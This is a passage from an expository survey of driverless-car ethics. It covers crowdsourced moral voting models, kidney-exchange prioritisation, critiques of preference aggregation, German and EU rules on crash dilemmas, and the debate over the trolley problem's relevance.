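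$$U_x \sim \mathcal{N}\left(\beta \cdot x,\ \tfrac{1}{2}\right) \qquad\qquad P(x \text{ preferred to } z) = \Phi\big(\beta \cdot (x - z)\big)$$

Here x and z are the lists of numbers that describe two outcomes, and each voter has their own list of weights, β, with one weight for each feature. The modelled utility of the first outcome, β·x, is the sum of its features multiplied by their weights. The voter's feeling about that outcome on a particular occasion, U_x, follows a bell curve centred on β·x with variance ½. The difference between U_x and U_z therefore has variance 1, so Φ, the cumulative probability of the standard bell curve, converts β·x − β·z into the probability that the voter chooses x over z.

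Suppose a voter's weights are −0.4 for each adult killed, −0.9 for each child killed and zero for everything else. The modelled utilities of killing one adult and killing one child then differ by 0.5, and Φ(0.5) is 0.69, so the model predicts that this voter will sacrifice the adult 69 per cent of the time. If saving the child means killing two adults, the gap shrinks to 0.1 and the prediction to 54 per cent. If it means killing three, the model predicts that the voter will usually sacrifice the child.

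Fitting the model means finding the weights that make a voter's actual answers most probable. The function to maximise has no false peaks where a search could get stuck, so a computer can fit the model 1.3 million times.

### One model for everybody

A car can't consult 1.3 million models in a split second, so they had to be combined into one. Ideally, the combined model would reproduce the average of the voters' rankings, but Noothigattu and colleagues found no straightforward way to compute such a model. They matched the voters' average utilities instead, which requires only averaging their weights. If one voter has weights of −0.4 for an adult and −0.9 for a child, and another has weights of −0.8 and −0.5, the combined model has weights of −0.6 and −0.7.

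The researchers still had to choose a voting rule. This is usually a hard problem in social choice theory, since reasonable rules can produce different winners from the same votes, but they proved that the choice hardly matters here. Their theorem covers every rule that is anonymous (it ignores who cast which vote), neutral (it treats all options alike) and monotonic (moving up in voters' rankings never hurts an option). When any such rule is applied to the rankings that the combined model generates, the option with the highest modelled utility wins or ties for first place. Most familiar rules qualify, including plurality voting and the Borda count, which awards points for each place in a ranking.

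The proof depends on the noise having the same spread for every option. If option a has a higher modelled utility than option b, then any ranking with a above b is at least as probable as the same ranking with the two swapped. A neutral and monotonic rule therefore can't accept b and reject a. So at run time the car can calculate the modelled utility of each option and take the highest, without holding a vote.

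This elegant result applies only to the combined model, which has a single set of weights. Once the researchers have averaged the weights, a lasting disagreement between two groups of voters looks the same as random variation around one shared view. They noted that the theorem would not cover a richer summary made of several models. The averaging step, rather than the voting rule, therefore determined how the system treated people who disagreed, and the researchers had chosen that step largely because it was easy to compute.

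### What the accuracy figures measure

Noothigattu and colleagues tested the combined model on 3,000 sets of options. It picked the same winner as a Borda count over the individual voters' models 98.2 per cent of the time when there were two options, and 95.1 per cent when there were ten. Averaging the models therefore gave nearly the same results as polling them one by one. Because both sides of the comparison come from the fitted models, the test doesn't establish that the system picks what real voters would pick. The researchers acknowledged that they couldn't check that, since nobody knows what the 1.3 million people would choose together.

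The researchers tested the method on 20 simulated voters whose true weights they knew, using ten features and five options. Models fitted to 30 comparisons per voter produced the right winner 84.3 per cent of the time, which rose to 92.4 per cent with 100 comparisons. The Moral Machine supplied only about 14 comparisons per voter, from which to estimate 23 weights. The researchers conceded that this might be too few for accurate individual models, but they expected much of the error to cancel out across so many people. They also reported that later work on the same data had improved the predictions by assuming that all voters' weights come from a common distribution, so that everyone's answers help to fit each model.

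The researchers also acknowledged that players may have answered carelessly or without understanding the dilemma. They noted that the features include gender and profession, which arguably shouldn't decide who dies, and leave out probabilities and degrees of injury. Procaccia, one of the Carnegie Mellon researchers, told the online magazine The Outline, "We are not saying that the system is ready for deployment", and called it a proof of concept.

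The method looked more practical outside driving. Some of the same researchers used it with 412 Food Rescue, a Pittsburgh charity that decides which organisations receive donated food. The voters were a few dozen donors, recipients, volunteers and staff who knew the work. Many answered up to 100 questions, and the resulting models predicted their comparisons with about 90 per cent accuracy.

### Moral features and kidney patients

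Conitzer's group at Duke, which held one of the 2015 grants, had published the basic idea slightly earlier. In *Moral Decision Making Frameworks for Artificial Intelligence*, Conitzer, Sinnott-Armstrong and colleagues (2017) suggested "letting our models of multiple people's moral values vote". They also thought that ordinary game theory left out some features people find morally relevant. Their example was a runaway train that will kill one person unless somebody diverts it towards another. The two choices are indistinguishable in the standard game diagram because one person dies either way. Many people still think that diverting the train is wrong, so the researchers proposed labelling one action at each decision point as the passive one.

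The group had planned from the start to learn from people's moral judgments, and it tried this on kidney exchange, in which patients with willing but incompatible donors swap donors. Software already searches for the set of swaps that allows the most transplants, but several sets often tie. *Adapting a Kidney Exchange Algorithm to Align with Human Values* (Freedman, Schaich Borg and colleagues, 2020) used public judgments to break those ties.

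The researchers first asked 100 people which features of patients a policy morally ought or ought not to take into account. The features people most often said it should consider were age, health-related behaviour and general health. Another 289 people then compared eight invented patients, who were 30 or 70 years old, drank rarely or heavily, and were either otherwise healthy or had skin cancer in remission. Each person judged all 28 pairs. The researchers turned the answers into scores with the Bradley–Terry model, in which the probability of choosing patient i over patient j is p_i/(p_i + p_j), where p_i is patient i's score. The same formula later became common in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains language models on people's comparisons of the models' answers.

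The healthy young patient who rarely drank scored 1, and the old heavy drinker with cancer scored 0.003. These scores predict people's choices and do not measure the worth of a life. Noothigattu and colleagues pointed out that if people prefer a young patient to an old one nine times in ten, it doesn't follow that saving the young one is worth nine times as much. Freedman and colleagues saw the same difficulty and replaced the scores with evenly spaced ones in the same order, which barely changed the results. They also never let the scores reduce the number of transplants in a round of matching, since their survey hadn't asked anyone to weigh two patients of one kind against three of another.

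In simulations of a five-year exchange, the standard software found a match for about 62 per cent of patients of every type. With the tie-breaking scores, the overall rate stayed the same, but patients of the most favoured type got a match nearly twice as often as those of the least favoured. Almost all of the change was among patients and donors with hard-to-match blood types. Freedman and colleagues did not recommend using their scores in a real exchange, where they thought doctors, patients and policymakers should help set the priorities.

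### From what people prefer to what is right

All of these systems turn facts about people's choices into instructions for a machine. Tae Wan Kim and John Hooker, also at Carnegie Mellon, and Thomas Donaldson of the University of Pennsylvania thought this step was a mistake. Their *Mimetic vs Anchored Value Alignment in Artificial Intelligence* (2018) contrasted "mimetic" alignment, which imitates people, with an "anchored" kind. Their *Grounding Value Alignment with Ethical Principles* (2019) applied the objection to the Moral Machine and the voting system by name.

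Kim and colleagues argue that no set of purely factual premises can establish what anyone ought to do. Few people are completely honest, but that does not make dishonesty right. Likewise, the fact that most players would spare an executive does not show that a car should. A designer could add the premise that machines ought to reflect human values, but they reject it because people cheat and whole societies have condoned slavery. A designer who removes the bad examples from the data is relying on their own moral principles, which then need a defence.

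Kim and colleagues used race as their example, as Bigman and Gray later did. A system that copied a prejudiced country's preferences would build the prejudice into its cars. The Moral Machine had left race out, but Kim and colleagues replied that leaving it out is itself an ethical choice, one that makes the results a less accurate picture of the culture and leaves the other preferences unexamined. They also warned against confusing two meanings of "utility". In the voting system, utility is a number that predicts choices, which may come from prejudice. Utilitarian philosophers use the word for something good in itself, such as happiness, so maximising the voting system's number need not increase happiness or any other such good.

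Conitzer and colleagues argued that a combined judgment might be morally better than any individual's, because combining judgments reduces the effect of one person's peculiar mistakes. This works for independent mistakes, but not for a prejudice that most people share. Freedman and colleagues partly addressed shared prejudice by first asking people which features should count. Most of their participants did not consider race an acceptable feature. This step screens out biases that people recognise and reject, but it still relies on a survey to decide what is acceptable.

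A better reply accepts the logic and supplies a different moral premise. When people disagree about what is right and someone has to set a rule, those who will live under the rule should have a say in it. This doesn't imply that the majority is right, any more than an election does. The Moral Machine team took a similar position in Behavioral Scientist's *Why We Should Crowdsource AI Ethics (and How to Do So Responsibly)*. They described the public's answers as information for policymakers, with oversight, and denied that whatever is popular is right. In *The Moral Psychology of AI and the Ethical Opt-Out Problem*, Bonnefon, Shariff and Rahwan added a practical reason to consult people: they can refuse to use a machine whose ethics they reject.

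Kim, Hooker and Donaldson's own proposal, in *Taking Principles Seriously* (2021), also has trouble with disagreement. They wanted to derive principles by reasoning and use observation only to check whether an action meets them. One principle is that a reason for acting must still make sense if everyone acts on it. Using an ambulance's siren on every trip would fail this test if drivers would ignore sirens once all ambulances did the same, and a survey of drivers could show whether they would. Another principle forbids actions that are bound to wreck someone else's legitimate plans. If a pedestrian dashes in front of a car while another vehicle follows close behind, the car must brake, because braking only risks a collision while driving on is sure to kill or badly injure the pedestrian. This is sensible, but as they noted, it isn't a trolley problem. Where every option is certain to kill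 someone, the principle would seem to forbid all of them. Philosophers also dispute such principles, and Kim and colleagues did not try to defend the ones they chose.

The objection therefore succeeds against anyone who treats the survey's winning answer as the right one. It is weaker against someone who treats the survey as a fair way to settle a disagreement, but that defence depends on the survey being fair to the people who lose.

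### What averaging does to a minority

In *Moral Machine or Tyranny of the Majority?*, Feffer, Heidari and Lipton (2023) examined the averaging step. They imagined a population split into a majority and a minority, with everyone in a group sharing the same weights, and asked how often averaging produces the minority's preferred choice when the two groups disagree.

Suppose only two features matter, the number of lives saved and whether the people saved were obeying the law. A majority of 60 per cent cares only about lives, and the other 40 per cent cares only about lawfulness. The majority's weights on the two features are (1, 0), the minority's are (0, 1), and the average across everyone is (0.6, 0.4). The groups disagree whenever one option is better on lives and the other is better on lawfulness, and the averaged rule then picks the minority's option only if the gap in lawfulness is more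 than one and a half times the gap in lives.

How often that happens depends on the cases that come up. Feffer and colleagues assumed that the differences between options point in every direction equally often. The minority's share of the disputed cases is then the angle between the average and the majority's arrow, divided by the angle between the two groups' arrows:

$$\frac{\arctan(0.4/0.6)}{90^\circ} \approx \frac{33.7^\circ}{90^\circ} \approx 0.37$$

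So 40 per cent of the people win about 37 per cent of the disputes. The shortfall is small here, but with averaging it grows as the groups disagree more. By the same formula, a 40 per cent minority whose arrow is at 150 degrees to the majority's wins about 26 per cent of disputes, and at 170 degrees about 11 per cent.

Whether this is unfair depends on the comparison. Averaging gives the minority more influence than a separate majority vote on each case, which would give it none, but less than proportional influence, the standard Feffer and colleagues applied. Their model also simplifies by giving both groups arrows of equal length. In the original system, a voter who follows a rule strictly gets larger weights than one who wavers, and so has more influence on the average.

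### When voters have a reason to exaggerate

The problem is bigger if people know how the system works and answer strategically. Feffer and colleagues let each group report any arrow of the standard length, honest or not. They proved that the majority can always find a report that makes the average point in exactly the same direction as its true preferences, whatever the minority reports.

In the example, the majority doesn't care about lawfulness. If it reports weights of about 0.75 for lives and −0.67 for lawfulness, as though it wanted lawbreakers to survive, the false weight on lawfulness cancels the minority's honest one. The average then counts only lives saved, and the minority's share of the disputes falls from 37 per cent to zero. Neither group can gain by changing its report alone, so the result is an equilibrium.

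Such an equilibrium exists only when the angle between the two groups' true preferences is less than 180° − arcsin(α/(1 − α)), where α is the minority's share of the population. For a minority of 40 per cent, the limit is about 138 degrees. Below the limit, the majority wins every dispute. Above it, at least one group always has a reason to change its report, so the outcome never settles. Feffer and colleagues argued informally that group members can produce these results without conspiring, as long as each person knows the sizes of the groups and the direction of the average.

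Players of the Moral Machine had little reason to exaggerate, because their clicks didn't control any cars. These findings therefore don't show that the players answered dishonestly. But voters in a real system might exaggerate if they knew that their answers would set the rule.

Other ways of combining the votes have their own drawbacks. Taking the median weight for each feature removes an individual's incentive to lie, but in this model the majority wins every dispute even when everyone is honest. Applying one randomly chosen person's preferences to everybody also rewards honesty, and gives a 40 per cent minority a 40 per cent chance of deciding. Economists have objected that this leaves too much to chance, especially for important decisions. Feffer and colleagues doubted that any formula could reconcile values that truly conflict, and suggested that people affected by such systems also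 need ways to argue with each other before anyone counts their votes.

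## What governments and carmakers did with the dilemma, 2016 to 2026

Noothigattu and colleagues designed their voting system for dilemmas that the law doesn't settle. A few months before they published it, a German government commission proposed a legal limit on how a car may choose between people, basing it on the constitution rather than on a survey. Germany enacted the limit in 2021, and the European Union adopted it the next year. In the United States, the president and the road safety agency considered the dilemma, but no binding rule resulted.

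### American guidance, with and without ethics

President Barack Obama guest-edited the November 2016 issue of *Wired* and chose Joi Ito, the director of the MIT Media Lab, for a conversation about AI. It was published online on 12 October, according to MIT News, when the Moral Machine, from Ito's lab, had been online for less than four months. Obama talked about lost jobs, inequality, lower wages and what he called the "classic problem" of a car that can swerve to avoid a pedestrian but might then hit a wall and kill the person inside. The Washington Examiner's *Obama geeks out over artificial intelligence* reported that he called this a moral decision and asked who would set the rules. Neither man proposed a rule, but Ito cited the finding of Bonnefon and colleagues that people liked the idea of cars that sacrifice their passengers but would not buy one.

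Obama's administration had given a partial answer the month before. In September 2016, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal agency responsible for vehicle safety, issued its *Federal Automated Vehicles Policy*. The policy listed the subjects that manufacturers should address before putting self-driving cars on the road, and the eleventh was "Ethical Considerations". A US Department of Transportation fact sheet, *DOT AV Policy*, described this as how manufacturers program vehicles to "address conflict dilemmas on the road".

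NHTSA wrote that most drivers want to be safe, keep moving and obey the law, and can usually do all three, but that these goals sometimes conflict. Its example, a double-parked vehicle blocking the lane, was nearly the same as Patrick Lin's fallen branch. The agency then discussed cases where a car may be able to protect one person only by making another less safe. It called this a "dilemma situation" and noted that the car's programming would greatly influence what happened to each person. It also made a point close to Goodall's, that software can contain a decision rule with serious ethical consequences even if nobody meant to write one.

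NHTSA asked manufacturers to decide "consciously and intentionally" whom to protect, and to develop the algorithms openly, with input from regulators, drivers, passengers and vulnerable road users such as cyclists. It did not tell them whom to protect, and it raised but did not settle whether cars should have to follow particular decision rules.

A year later, under President Trump, NHTSA replaced the policy with *Automated Driving Systems 2.0* (2017), whose twelve safety elements do not include ethics. In a paperwork filing, the agency listed the three elements it had removed: ethical considerations, privacy, and registration and certification. In an endnote to the new guidance, it still calls ethics and privacy "important elements for entities to deliberate" and refers readers to a web page. The Competitive Enterprise Institute, a free-market advocacy group, welcomed the change. Its *NHTSA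 Releases Improved Federal Automated Driving System Guidance* attributed the change to the lack of any consensus on the right ethical framework for these systems, though the agency may have had other reasons.

Removing the ethics item had little legal effect. The 2017 guidance that dropped it is voluntary, with no means of enforcement, and the item had never specified what a company's cars must do in a crash. Companies lost a prompt to explain their reasoning in public, and few now seem likely to publish such explanations. When NHTSA applied in February 2025 to renew its approval for collecting voluntary safety disclosures, it lowered the expected number of responses from 20 to 4 in its filing for *Automated Driving Systems 2.0* (2025).

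### The Mercedes remark

The same month as Obama's interview, Mercedes-Benz appeared to answer the question directly. Christoph von Hugo, a manager of driver assistance and active safety at the company, told *Car and Driver* that if a car can be sure of saving one person, it should save the one inside. Many news outlets reported that Mercedes would sacrifice pedestrians for its customers.

Von Hugo's reasoning was more careful than the headlines suggested. He argued that real crashes are complicated, so a car that sacrifices its passengers can't predict what will happen next to the people it tried to spare. It should therefore protect the people it can protect with certainty. This argument rests on uncertainty and doesn't assume that a passenger's life is worth more. It would still systematically favour passengers, because a car usually has more information about them than about anyone outside.

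Mercedes's parent company, Daimler, disowned the remark within days. It said that neither programmers nor automated systems had the right to weigh the value of human lives, and that German law did not allow choosing one person over another. The news site Zeit Online reported the affair with the headline that a Mercedes driver's life is worth no more than anyone else's (cited in Kirchmair, 2023, *How to Regulate Moral Dilemmas Involving Self-Driving Cars*).

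In its retraction, Daimler committed to not ranking lives but didn't explain what the car would do instead. A car built not to choose between two people still brakes or steers in some direction. Even so, the company's position was close to the one the German government's advisers adopted the following summer, and one of those advisers sat on Daimler's board of management.

### The German commission's rules

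Germany's transport minister, Alexander Dobrindt, set up the Ethics Commission on Automated and Connected Driving, which first met on 30 September 2016. Udo Di Fabio, a former judge of the Federal Constitutional Court, led its fourteen members. They included law professors, a philosopher, a Catholic bishop, the president of the country's largest motoring club, the head of its consumer federation, and executives from Daimler and Volkswagen. One of the five working groups dealt only with unavoidable harm. The commission published 20 rules in June 2017.

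Most of the rules cover matters other than choosing victims, such as liability, hacking, the ownership of driving data, and the moment when the software hands control back to a person. Under the second rule, the state should license automated driving systems only if they are expected to do less harm than human drivers. Under the fifth, designers should prevent dilemmas from arising by restricting cars to roads they can handle, improving sensors and brakes, and having the cars drive defensively. Rules 7, 8 and 9 cover the dilemmas that still occur.

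Rule 7 puts human life above animals and property. The commission discussed exceptions in which damaging property could end up hurting more people. A car that hits a road tanker to avoid injuring someone might cause an oil spill, and one that damages the power grid might black out a city. The commission kept the rule anyway because it was technically feasible and would prevent the most harm in most cases.

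Rule 8 concerns choices between one human life and another, which the commission thought nobody could standardise or program in a way that was beyond ethical question. It based this on German law, under which a driver who kills one person in an emergency to save several acts unlawfully but is not necessarily culpable. A court judges the particular case afterwards and can forgive the driver without approving a general rule for others to follow, but a programmer has to write the general rule in advance. The commission therefore recommended that an independent public agency collect the lessons of crashes as they happened.

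Rule 9 bans any choice of victims by "personal features (age, gender, physical or mental constitution)". It also forbids offsetting victims against one another, but allows that "general programming to reduce the number of personal injuries may be justifiable". The rule also bars people who help create the risks of traffic from sacrificing people who don't.

The two middle provisions seem to conflict, since software that reduces injuries will sometimes steer towards one person instead of five. The commission began its explanation with a 2006 ruling in which the Constitutional Court struck down a law allowing the air force to shoot down a hijacked airliner. The court held that the state may not sacrifice innocent people to save others, because this reduces them to instruments. The commission thought that programming a car in advance was different, because nobody yet knows who the victims will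 be. If the software lowers the risk to every road user equally, it is beforehand in the interest of everyone, including the people it later harms. The commission compared this to compulsory vaccination, which protects everybody but injures a few people whom nobody can identify in advance.

For example, a car with failed brakes must steer towards either five people or one person standing alone, and each of the six is equally likely to be the one alone. Each has a one in six chance of dying if the car is programmed to steer towards the single person, and a five in six chance if it is programmed to steer towards the five. All six should prefer the first program, even though it will kill one of them.

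But the argument only works if the risks are equal. Cyclists, for example, might be the lone victim much more often than people in cars. A program that saved lives overall by moving danger onto cyclists would fail the commission's own test. The commission also refused to accept the conclusion its argument suggests, that a car may sacrifice one person to save several, and it still classed any killing by an automated vehicle as wrong. It thought the answer might differ where several people were already in imminent danger and the only question was how many of them would survive, but its members could not agree on that case and asked for more research.

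The commission's members were also uneasy about who decides. In their example, a car on a hillside road detects children playing ahead and can avoid them only by going over a cliff. A human driver can choose to risk his own life, but if a programmer makes that choice for him, even correctly, he no longer decides about his own death. The commission concluded that the state should not oblige people in cars to sacrifice themselves, though this is in some tension with its rule that those who create a traffic risk must not sacrifice the uninvolved. The rules do not define "uninvolved", and it is unclear whether a pedestrian on a crossing would count.

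### Age in the rules and in the survey

The ban on personal features conflicts with one of the Moral Machine's clearest results, the preference for sparing the young. Awad and colleagues pointed this out when they published the results in *Nature* in 2018. They didn't think the commission had to follow public opinion, but they warned that a government that forbids cars from favouring children should expect to defend that rule after a crash.

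The commission finished more than a year before the survey's results came out, so it had not overruled them. The Moral Machine recorded which of two outcomes people preferred, while the commission asked what the state may permit under a constitution that protects each person's dignity. On that view, the size of a majority is irrelevant, much as a majority could not vote to make some people's murders less serious.

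It is also unclear whether the public disagrees with the commission. The commission's position looks unpopular when people are forced to choose, but most of Bigman and Gray's participants wanted cars to ignore age when they were asked directly and had that option.

### What Germany put into law

When the commission reported, Dobrindt called its work the world's first guidelines for automated driving and told reporters, "We are now implementing these guidelines", according to Traffic Technology Today. The government introduced a bill four years later. The relevant clause, in Bundestag's *Entwurf eines Gesetzes zur Änderung des Straßenverkehrsgesetzes und des Pflichtversicherungsgesetzes* (2021), requires every self-driving vehicle to have an accident-avoidance system that meets three conditions:

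1. Its design must aim to avoid and reduce damage.
2. If it can't avoid harming one legally protected interest or another, it must consider how important each is, with human life first.
3. If it can't avoid endangering one human life or another, it must not give any further weight to personal characteristics.

A parliamentary committee recommended the bill with amendments, and the Bundestag records that the governing parties and the liberal FDP voted for it. The Library of Congress's *Germany* (2021) reports that the law came into force on 28 July 2021 and that the government traced these conditions to the Ethics Commission in its explanatory memorandum.

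Here a debate about trolley cases did help to change a rule. The manufacturer has to make a binding declaration that its vehicle meets the conditions, and without that declaration the Federal Motor Transport Authority can't issue an operating permit. The law, however, took over only part of the commission's position:

| Choice | Ethics Commission, 2017 | German law, 2021 | Moral Machine users |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
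| People or animals and property | People first | Human life first | Strongly favoured people over pets |
| More deaths or fewer | General programming to reduce injuries may be justifiable, but no offsetting of victims | No explicit rule on numbers | Strongly favoured fewer deaths |
| Age, gender and fitness | Forbidden as grounds for choice | Forbidden as personal characteristics | Strongly favoured the young; less strongly women and the fit |
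| People in the car or outside it | Those who create the risk must not sacrifice the uninvolved | No explicit rule | Slightly favoured pedestrians |

The law's most important gap concerns whether a car may weigh the number of people at risk. *Autonomous vehicles law and regulation in Germany*, a guide by the law firm CMS, notes that the law does not explicitly prohibit "quantitative assessments". A manufacturer might therefore argue that its car may steer towards one person instead of five, while a critic could reply that the constitution still forbids it. The commission had failed to agree on this question, and parliament left it unresolved.

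Kirchmair, a legal scholar at the University of the Bundeswehr in Munich, considers this too cautious for a law that Germany hoped other countries would copy. He argues that legislators should decide such cases, rather than companies or car owners. He reads the right to life in the European Convention on Human Rights as requiring states to take measures that save lives, which gives a prominent place to minimising harm, potentially even where that means weighing lives against each other.

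Kirchmair also thinks that the commission misunderstood the history of the dilemma. The commission said that lawyers already knew such cases as the "trolley problem", and cited a 1951 article by the criminal lawyer Hans Welzel. In Welzel's example, a runaway freight car is heading for a crowded passenger train, and a railway official switches it onto a siding, where it kills three workers. In 1915, half a century before Foot's essay, the German jurist Josef Kohler had already imagined a driver who can't stop in time and can only choose whether to hit the people ahead, to the left or to the right.

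Kohler and Welzel asked whether a court should punish the person who steered. Kohler answered "certainly not". Foot and Thomson were looking for moral principles. Neither pair meant to write instructions for drivers, let alone for software, and Kirchmair warns against reading such instructions into their work. His warning is sound, though the commission had partly anticipated it in Rule 8, which is based on the same distinction between judging a driver afterwards and writing a rule beforehand.

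It is unclear whether the ban has changed any car's behaviour. The commission admitted that no system yet had the information to predict who would be hurt in a crash, and how badly, as reliably as textbook cases assume. A car that can't tell a pensioner from a student can't favour the student, so it already complies. The ban does rule out a future car that could tell them apart and favour one, and it may reassure people who had heard that cars would rank them.

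The same law has a single prohibition for the rare conflict between lives, but it sets out a detailed procedure for everyday conflicts between obeying traffic rules and keeping moving, such as Lin's fallen branch. If a car can continue only by breaking a traffic rule, it must first put itself into a state of minimal risk, which will often mean stopping. It then proposes a manoeuvre to a human "technical supervisor" outside the vehicle and sends the data needed to judge it. The supervisor is responsible for deciding whether to allow the manoeuvre. If the supervisor orders a manoeuvre that would endanger somebody, the car must refuse and return to the state of minimal risk.

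In June 2022, the Bundesministerium für Digitales und Verkehr's *Autonome-Fahrzeuge-Genehmigungs-und-Betriebs-Verordnung* (2022) added the technical details of approval and operation. A law of 12 May 2026 amended the ordinance. In 2026, the Bundestag's research service still described Germany as an international forerunner in legislation on automated driving.

### Europe turns to risk

In September 2020 a group of experts advising the European Commission published *Ethics of Connected and Automated Vehicles*, which made 20 recommendations. Bonnefon, whose surveys had helped make the dilemma famous, chaired the group. The experts doubted that anyone could regulate exactly what a car does in an unavoidable crash. They proposed looking instead at how the car distributes risk the rest of the time, much as Goodall had in 2014.

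The experts considered a car's behaviour in a dilemma potentially ethical if it follows from this continuous distribution of risk and the distribution aims to make roads safer and promote equality between kinds of road user. They also suggested that cars might have to behave differently around pedestrians and cyclists to give them the same protection as other people. This would help to decide between Awad and colleagues' two imaginary programs, which differ in how many of the people killed are cyclists.

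The recommendations were not binding. In August 2022, the EU adopted Implementing Regulation 2022/1426, which set technical rules for approving fully automated vehicles and included a ban in almost the same words as the German commission's. To get type approval in the EU, a driving system must not weigh people by their personal characteristics when a risk to one human life or another is unavoidable.

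The United Nations body that sets international vehicle standards took a different approach in Regulation 157, adopted in 2020 for cars that drive themselves in motorway traffic. The regulation requires that the system cause no collision that is reasonably foreseeable and preventable, and that it avoid a collision whenever it can do so safely without causing another. The second requirement does not cover trolley cases, in which saving one person endangers another. Mercedes received one of the first approvals under the regulation in December 2021, as Kirchmair notes, five years after von Hugo's remark.

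Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires ministers to publish a statement of safety principles, meant to ensure that authorised vehicles are at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers" and that roads are safer with them than without. The Act doesn't specify whom a car should protect in a crash. In June 2025 the government announced plans to bring the full system into force in the second half of 2027.

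Regulators can check a standard of this kind by comparing a car's crashes with those of good drivers, but they can't easily test how a car would weigh people's ages. An average can still hide extra deaths among cyclists, the trade-off that Lin had raised, so regulators would also need figures for each group of road users.

### Company reports and general AI policy

Carmakers said little about dilemmas after the Mercedes affair. Martinho and colleagues read the business and technical reports of companies with permits to test self-driving cars in California. None discussed a trolley-type moral dilemma, although some alluded to extreme situations in which a crash might be unavoidable. The companies wrote mainly about safety and cybersecurity, and appeared to be limiting their liability by following traffic law and designing their cars to avoid collisions.

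Companies may have stayed silent because their engineers thought the cases irrelevant, as many engineers told the Moral Machine's developers. Company lawyers also had good reason to avoid the subject, since a published rule about whom to hit would be useful evidence for a victim's family. Public reports can't show which motive mattered more, and they are poor evidence of what the software does.

Policy papers on AI in general used the dilemma less than its fame would suggest. In March 2018 the European Group on Ethics in Science and New Technologies, which advises the European Commission, discussed it in a statement on AI and robotics, mainly to criticize it. The group thought trolley cases encouraged people to treat ethics as a calculation about lives lost and saved, and distracted them from the earlier design decisions that led to the predicament.

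Dodig-Crnkovic, Holstein and Pelliccione used that statement as one source for a checklist in *Future Intelligent Autonomous Robots, Ethical by Design* (2021). They gathered ethical requirements for self-driving cars from the research literature and AI guidelines, and found that nearly all of them applied to other robots too. The list includes safety, security, privacy, transparency, reliability, responsibility and freedom of choice. It has no entry for unavoidable crashes. The closest entry is algorithmic fairness, which forbids a system to discriminate by race, gender, age, wealth or social status, much as Germany's rule does for cars. Under safety, they listed weaknesses in machine-learning software, trade-offs between safety and cost, and the need for people to be able to step in when a system fails.

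## The argument over whether the dilemma was a distraction, 2016 to 2022

Between 2016 and 2022, philosophers, engineers and psychologists argued over whether the driverless dilemma belonged in car ethics at all. The European Group on Ethics was among those who thought trolley cases drew attention away from better questions. Critics had different reasons for calling the dilemma a distraction. Some thought such crashes would hardly ever happen, and others that driving involves risk rather than known outcomes. Some objected to studying one car's choice instead of the rules for all cars, and some feared that the publicity was putting people off a safer way to travel. Answering one of these complaints often doesn't answer the others.

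### Crashes too rare to plan for

Julian De Freitas, Sam Anthony and George Alvarez circulated *Doubting Driverless Dilemmas* in 2019. They argued that the dilemmas are too contrived to be useful in practice and should not inform engineering or policy. According to *How Safe Are Driverless Cars?*, a popular summary of their argument, a driver who suddenly notices a girl on a bicycle and a homeless man on the shoulder will try to avoid both, and will rarely have to choose between them. They also thought such dilemmas virtually impossible to detect, because a car would have to work out in an instant that it was bound to hit somebody but could still choose whom.

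The philosopher Johannes Himmelreich argued that those two conditions seldom hold together, a point Keeling (2019) discusses in *Why Trolley Problems Matter for the Ethics of Automated Vehicles*. A car going slowly enough to make a meaningful choice can probably avoid the dilemma, and one going too fast to avoid it probably has too little control to choose. Rebecca Davnall reached a related conclusion from the physics of braking in *Solving the Single-Vehicle Self-Driving Car Trolley Problem* (2019). A tyre has only so much grip, and a car that uses some of it to turn has less left for slowing down. Davnall argued that, given how little the car will know, braking in a straight line is always least risky.

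Davnall's rule is the most practical result of this complaint, because engineers can follow it without ranking people. It applies to a car in working order, as Nyholm (2023) points out in *Ethical Accident Algorithms for Autonomous Vehicles and the Trolley Problem*, whereas the brakes had failed in every Moral Machine scenario.

Some defenders of the dilemma replied with cases that could happen, such as Goodall's bus on the bridge. Keeling, a philosopher at the University of Bristol, instead granted for the sake of argument that cars would never face a trolley case, and argued that the cases matter anyway. He compared them to the ideal gas law, PV = nRT, which relates a gas's pressure, volume and temperature. The law assumes particles that take up no space and bounce off each other perfectly. No such gas exists, but the law still describes the behavior of many real gases. A trolley case similarly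 reduces an act to a few features, so that a philosopher can change one of them and see whether the act is still permissible.

Keeling used a thought experiment to test a claim by De Freitas and colleagues that the main safety goal for any driver is to avoid harm. A motorcyclist is skidding towards a crowd on the pavement. If a self-driving car brakes, the motorcyclist slides into the pedestrians and kills them. If it accelerates into the motorcyclist, it kills him but deflects the skid and saves them. A car programmed only to minimise harm would have to hit him. Keeling thought it was permissible for the car to brake instead, and concluded that it matters morally whether a car does harm or merely allows it.

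De Freitas and colleagues could fairly answer that they had written "main", not "only". But an engineer who programs software only to minimise expected harm has adopted the view that Keeling attacks, and the motorcyclist case is a good test of that view. The comparison with gases is weaker when philosophers want to establish a principle, because they cannot measure how far a real case departs from an ideal one, as physicists can with a gas, and they still disagree about the ideal cases.

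Keeling agreed with Himmelreich that a car could not run an algorithm that takes a trolley case as input and returns the permissible actions. Some philosophers had designed such algorithms. Derek Leben's, for instance, picks the action that gives the best odds to the person with the worst chance of survival. But a car won't know everyone's chances of survival, and much of its software learns from data instead of following written rules. Keeling argued that trolley cases might still show designers what makes an action right, even though they don't give the car a procedure for choosing one. LaCroix's *Moral Dilemmas for Moral Machines* (2022) makes a related objection to using dilemmas as benchmarks for ethical software.

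### Driving as a series of guesses

Even if cars did face such crashes, they would not know the outcomes in advance. Goodall (2016), in *Away from Trolley Problems and Toward Risk Management*, described a car that estimates a 90 per cent chance that there is a pedestrian on the pavement ahead, a 70 per cent chance that she will run into the road, and a 98 per cent chance that its blind spot is clear. The trolley problem can't help decide whether the car should change lanes, because it sets all these probabilities at 0 or 100 per cent. Goodall still valued it as a way to test a crash strategy for bad behaviour. But he worried that if it became the only ethical problem the public had heard of, critics could dismiss the whole field by pointing out that the example was unrealistic.

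He recommended risk management, which rests on the same sum as his 2014 formula, the size of each bad outcome multiplied by its probability. His illustration came from a Google patent. A car has stopped behind a large truck that hides the traffic light, and it could see the light by moving into the left lane. The patent lists what might go wrong, with magnitudes that are only examples:

| Bad event | Magnitude | Probability | Penalty |
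| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A large truck hits the car | 5,000 | 0.01% | 0.5 |
| An oncoming vehicle hits the car | 20,000 | 0.01% | 2 |
| A vehicle in the left lane hits the car from behind | 10,000 | 0.03% | 3 |
| The car hits a pedestrian who runs into the road | 100,000 | 0.001% | 1 |
| The car loses what its camera sees from here | 10 | 10% | 1 |
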